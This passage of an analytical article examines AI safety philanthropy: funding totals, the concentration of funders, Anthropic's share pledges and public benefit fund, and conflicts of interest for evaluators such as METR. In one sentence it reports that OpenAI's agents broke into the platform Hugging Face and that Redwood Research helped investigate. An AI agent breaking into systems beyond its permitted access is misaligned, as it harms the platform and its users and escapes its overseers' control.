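The total is about $435 million to $545 million for 2025 and $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion for 2026. The assumptions that half of Longview's money overlaps and that half of Macroscopic's goes to AI safety are arbitrary, but they change the 2025 total by only $45 million. Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are the largest uncertainties for 2026, accounting for $500 million of the $850 million difference between the low and high totals.

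The range leaves out recipients' announcements, such as *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, because they mostly describe money already counted. It also leaves out most individual donors, so even the high estimate for 2025 could be too low.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has a 2025/26 budget of £66 million, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. Including it would raise the 2025 range to roughly $520 million to $630 million. Including the companies' own teams would make the range almost meaningless, because plausible estimates for Anthropic alone run from tens of millions of dollars to more than $1 billion.

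To estimate the money available for work in each year, Coefficient Giving's grants must be spread over the years they cover. Under the same two-year assumption, with the other rows unchanged, the range falls to about $270 million to $375 million for 2025 and $670 million to $1.4 billion for 2026. Other funders also make multi-year grants, so the true figures for 2026 are probably lower.

The total for technical research alone is much smaller. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $157 million to it, Schmidt Sciences $10 million, and SFF between $4 million and $9 million, for a total of a little over $170 million. Longview, Macroscopic and others also gave money, but they have not said how much. There is no equivalent total for 2026 yet, though Coefficient Giving's grants to Resolution and Redwood alone come to at least $230 million.

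## How concentrated the funding is, and what it depends on

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the AI safety money that Manifund counted for 2025. In its summer estimates, Manifund put Coefficient Giving's share of 2026 giving at about 56 percent, even though it expected Coefficient Giving's grants to more than double.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) takes every funder into account, whereas the largest share doesn't show how the other funders divide the rest. The index is the sum of the squares of all the funders' shares. A single funder gives 1, two equal funders give 0.5, and a hundred equal funders give 0.01. The table applies the index to Manifund's figures, which are in millions of dollars and include $3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2025.

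| Funder | 2025 | Share | Share squared | Expected 2026 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 0.521 | 1,000 | 56% | 0.316 |
| Longview | 60 | 11% | 0.012 | 350 | 20% | 0.039 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 0 | 250 | 14% | 0.020 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 6% | 0.004 | 30 | 2% | 0.000 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 0.003 | 100 | 6% | 0.003 |
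| Four smaller funders | 29 | 5% | 0.001 | 50 | 3% | 0.000 |
| Total | 554 | | 0.54 | 1,780 | | 0.38 |

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, which is 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026. Nearly all of the 2025 index comes from Coefficient Giving's row, so for that year the index adds little information beyond Coefficient Giving's share of the total.

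The fall in concentration may not be real, because it depends on Manifund's guesses for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. Under the previous section's low assumptions, Coefficient Giving's share rises from 81 to 83 percent and the index from 0.66 to 0.71. Under the high assumptions, the share falls from 73 to 56 percent and the index from 0.56 to 0.36.

### Adding other money and regrouping the funders

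The next table varies what the expected 2026 figures include or how they group the funders. For company spending, it uses the earlier estimates, which attribute half of the total to Anthropic, and splits the other half equally among three companies.

| Change to the 2026 figures | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 0.38 |
| Add the UK AI Security Institute's £60 million budget | 54% | 0.35 |
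| Also add companies' safety staff, $260 million | 47% | 0.27 |
| Also add those teams' computing, for a company total of $1.28 billion | 32% | 0.18 |
| Use SFF's actual 2026 round, with Moskovitz's part moved to Coefficient Giving | 57% | 0.38 |
| Treat early investors in Anthropic as one funder | 65% | 0.48 |
| Add the OpenAI Foundation to that group | 79% | 0.66 |

Funding looks much less concentrated when company money is included, but a nonprofit laboratory can't apply for the money Anthropic budgets for its safety team's salaries. The first row is therefore more relevant to an organisation that depends on grants.

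Grouping money by original donor barely changes the concentration index, because Moskovitz's $29 million through SFF is small next to Coefficient Giving's total. Splitting Longview's row by client could change it more. The row combines an unknown number of clients, and if ten clients each gave an equal share, the index would fall from 0.38 to 0.34.

The last two rows measure a different kind of concentration, because the index counts two funders as separate even if both hold the same shares and would have to cut their grants in the same month. In May 2021 Anthropic announced a $124 million funding round led by Tallinn. The other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which is now Macroscopic. People or organisations behind four of the field's main funders therefore invested in the same company at the same time.

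At most 65 percent of the funding depends on Anthropic through these four. They may have sold shares since, and all of them have other money.

### Who holds shares in AI companies

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not profit personally from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Good Ventures is the obvious candidate, but its latest return on ProPublica only runs to June 2024, too early to show the transfer. If the foundation received the shares, its return for the year to June 2025 should describe them and give their value, because foundations must itemise large gifts of property.

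Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic writing on social media, says Good Ventures holds the shares. He values them at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and says they make up most of the foundation's portfolio.

The growth is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and its last private share price before the public offering implied a value of about $1 trillion, roughly 16 times as much. The claim that the shares make up a majority of the foundation's assets is more doubtful, because the foundation already had $7.94 billion of assets in June 2024. If those assets kept their value, a $7.7 billion stake would be just under half of the total. Two months after Bass's post, the couple's spokesman would not say where the shares were, so the size of any Good Ventures holding remains unconfirmed.

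Anthropic's prospectus is unlikely to settle the matter. US rules require a company to name outside shareholders only if they own more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares, and a stake worth $7.7 billion was less than 1 percent of the company. Tallinn's part in the 2021 round is public, but because of the same gap in disclosure, there is no reliable figure for how many shares he still owns.

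If Bass's figure is right, the holding was worth about $11 billion at the closing price on 23 November 2026. If the price then fell by 80 percent and the foundation's other assets stayed at their June 2024 level, its total assets would fall from about $19 billion to $10 billion, still more than in 2024. A crash in Anthropic's shares alone would probably threaten the recent expansion of Coefficient Giving's grants more than its ability to give at the level of a few years ago. A wider fall in technology shares would be worse, because Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also develops AI.

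The minimum annual payout also depends on what kind of nonprofit holds the shares. A private foundation with $11 billion would have to pay out about $570 million a year, while a donor-advised fund would have no minimum.

The OpenAI Foundation's holding is much larger and better documented. It owns 26 percent of OpenAI. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values that stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion. That was the valuation in an October 2025 share sale, so the figure may be out of date.

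The foundation's goal of $1 billion in grants for 2026 is less than 1 percent of that stake. Manifund's guess that $250 million would go to AI safety refers to a programme called AI resilience, led by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of AI models. If it divided the money equally among them, model safety would get about $63 million, and alignment research only part of that.

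The foundation is also unusually close to OpenAI. It can appoint the company's board, and the two boards largely overlap. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*, "That does not speak to independent decision-making." Bell's foundation has since faced a similar question because it now manages a $50 million fund paid for by Anthropic.

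### Anthropic's pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have said that they will give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the offering price of $83 on 18 November 2026, the pledge was therefore worth:

7 × 240 million × $83 × 0.8 = $112 billion

That value has changed a great deal in less than a year.

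| Price used | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|
| Company valuation of $380 billion, February 2026 | $38 billion |
| Latest private price, October 2026 (about $59 a share) | $79 billion |
| Offering price, $83 | $112 billion |
| Close on the first day of trading, $97.17 | $131 billion |
| Close on 23 November, $87.64 | $118 billion |

The first figure is an estimate from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and the second matches the nearly $80 billion given in Sataua (2026), *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The pledge roughly tripled in value between February and November, though none of the founders promised a larger share.

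Anthropic's founders can withdraw their pledges. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus, which describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

The company has separately put 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of its stock, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. The board may add another 2 percent of the stock each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. If the baseline is the offering price, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

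Little of this money may go to alignment. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), safety and interpretability research will stay inside the company because it has commercial value too. The fund could instead make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, for example in response to AI's effects on jobs. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity, so it won't file a Form 990. Outsiders will depend on what Anthropic chooses to publish, and the company has not yet announced a timetable for giving the money away.

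Employees' gifts look more promising for alignment research. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion of stock, which would bring $53 billion in matching shares at $95 each. Those figures give an average match of 2.3 to 1, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged stock came from longer-serving employees.

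A lock-up prevents most holders of these shares from selling them for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, though it could end sooner after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Many employees can't give away most of their shares before then either, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, though they may be able to sell some shares after about 180.

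| Source | Value at $87.64 a share | When the shares can move | Announced for alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $118 billion | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | None |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable | None |
| Employees' pledges and matching shares | About $70 billion | Mostly by May 2027 | Unknown |

Anthropic has already announced some gifts of money: $200 million for work on AI and jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits, $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and $40 million for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. None of this $440 million is for alignment research, although the $40 million would count under a definition that includes policy advocacy.

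Even a small share of the employees' money would add substantially to alignment funding. If donors spend the $70 billion evenly over ten years and the share price doesn't change, each 1 percent that goes to alignment research would provide $70 million a year. Five percent would provide $350 million a year, about twice the technical commitments documented for 2025. No good evidence supports either percentage. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, but that movement also supports global health and animal welfare, and some employees are already giving to political campaigns.

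Broader forecasts are little help in estimating future funding for alignment research. According to Stan, Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but that figure covers every cause and depends on both OpenAI and Anthropic selling shares to the public.

Anthropic's pledges, like the FTX Future Fund's, depend on the price of one company's shares. But Anthropic sells a real product. The blogger and biosecurity researcher Jeff Kaufman also told Transformer that gifts from shares Anthropic employees had legitimately earned would not be clawed back as FTX's were. A fall in the share price would reduce future gifts but would not affect past ones.

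### Can people funded by AI wealth judge AI companies?

Some nonprofits that depend on this money also examine the companies that produced it. METR, for example, tests what AI models can do and reviews companies' risk assessments. Bass argues that METR cannot be a genuine third party because it relies on funders whose wealth includes Anthropic stock, so a report that damaged Anthropic would also damage METR's prospects. He adds that the same funders pay for journalism about the dangers of AI, and that this journalism increases demand for evaluators.

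Donors could also influence the field without anyone softening a report. Those with shares in AI companies may sincerely prefer groups that work with the companies, and those groups would then grow faster than groups that want to stop the companies. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding it "because they serve Anthropic's interests." Transformer predicts that PauseAI and MIRI will get little of the money from sales of Anthropic stock, while organisations that run evaluations or do alignment research could get a lot.

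Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Open Philanthropy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's co-founders, which shows how hard it would be to keep the company entirely separate from the people who fund those nonprofits.

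METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It says it has usually been stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. This contradicts Bass's claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, but it does not fully answer his point about investors, because the policy as METR described it does not rule out a donor who merely owns shares. SFF's lists show that Tallinn, one such donor, funded a $204,000 award to METR in 2024.

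Other grantees have looser rules. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees when Transformer checked in early 2026.

Coefficient Giving has conceded that its share of the funding is too concentrated and asked other donors to correct its "blind spots." Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their personal profit from Anthropic, and Moskovitz said on the day its shares began trading that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Giving up the profit weakens the charge of greed, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a higher share price would still let their nonprofit give away more.

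The conflict of interest doesn't always favour AI companies. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, to help investigate how its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If Redwood's funding biased its work at all, it might have made Redwood harsher on OpenAI, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor. Similarly, Tallinn helped to finance Anthropic, but in 2025 SFF recommended about $1.6 million of his money for MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

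Most reporting on the dispute depends on the same few funders as the organisations it covers. Transformer, for example, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder and that Longview has given money to its publisher.

Financial records can show who paid an evaluator, when, and how much of its income came from one source. They can sometimes show that the payer owned shares in a company under review, but not that the money changed a finding. To show that, a researcher would need to compare the evaluator's reports on different companies, or its reports before and after a large grant, and know what a disinterested evaluator would have written.

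Records are even less useful for testing Elmore's accusation, because most grant lists omit rejected applicants. PauseAI US could be missing from Coefficient Giving's database because the funder wanted to protect Anthropic, doubted that protests work, or worried about politics, and the database doesn't show which. A funder could make the question easier to study by publishing its rejections with short reasons, though many applicants would probably object.

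The critics have shown that the incentive exists, at least for organisations funded by known shareholders. It is not yet known whether the incentive has affected anyone's judgement. METR has refused some donations, which is modest evidence that evaluators take that possibility seriously.

### Are nonprofits with few funders weaker?

Some recipients depend very heavily on one funder. Coefficient Giving's grant could account for up to 96 percent of the money FAR.AI announced for 2025.

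Research on nonprofits gives only weak support to the idea that concentrated funding makes an organisation fragile. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (Hung and Hager, 2019) combined the results of 40 studies and found that organisations with more varied income were, on average, in slightly better financial health.

The studies' findings differ partly because they measure different things. *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (Carroll and Stater, 2009) found that varied income made revenue steadier from year to year. *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity* (Chikoto and Neely, 2014) found that concentrated income went with faster growth in financial capacity. Both findings can be true. Raising money from many sources takes staff time, which an organisation with one committed supporter can spend on its work for as long as that supporter stays.

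Most of this research also measures variety in types of income, such as donations, fees and investment returns, rather than the number of donors. A laboratory with a thousand small donors and one with a single billionaire donor would both count as completely concentrated, because all their income is donations. The findings therefore provide little evidence on whether FAR.AI would be financially safer with five funders than with one.

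Savings like those MIRI has relied on since 2022 may protect a research group better than more donors would, particularly if those donors all own the same shares.
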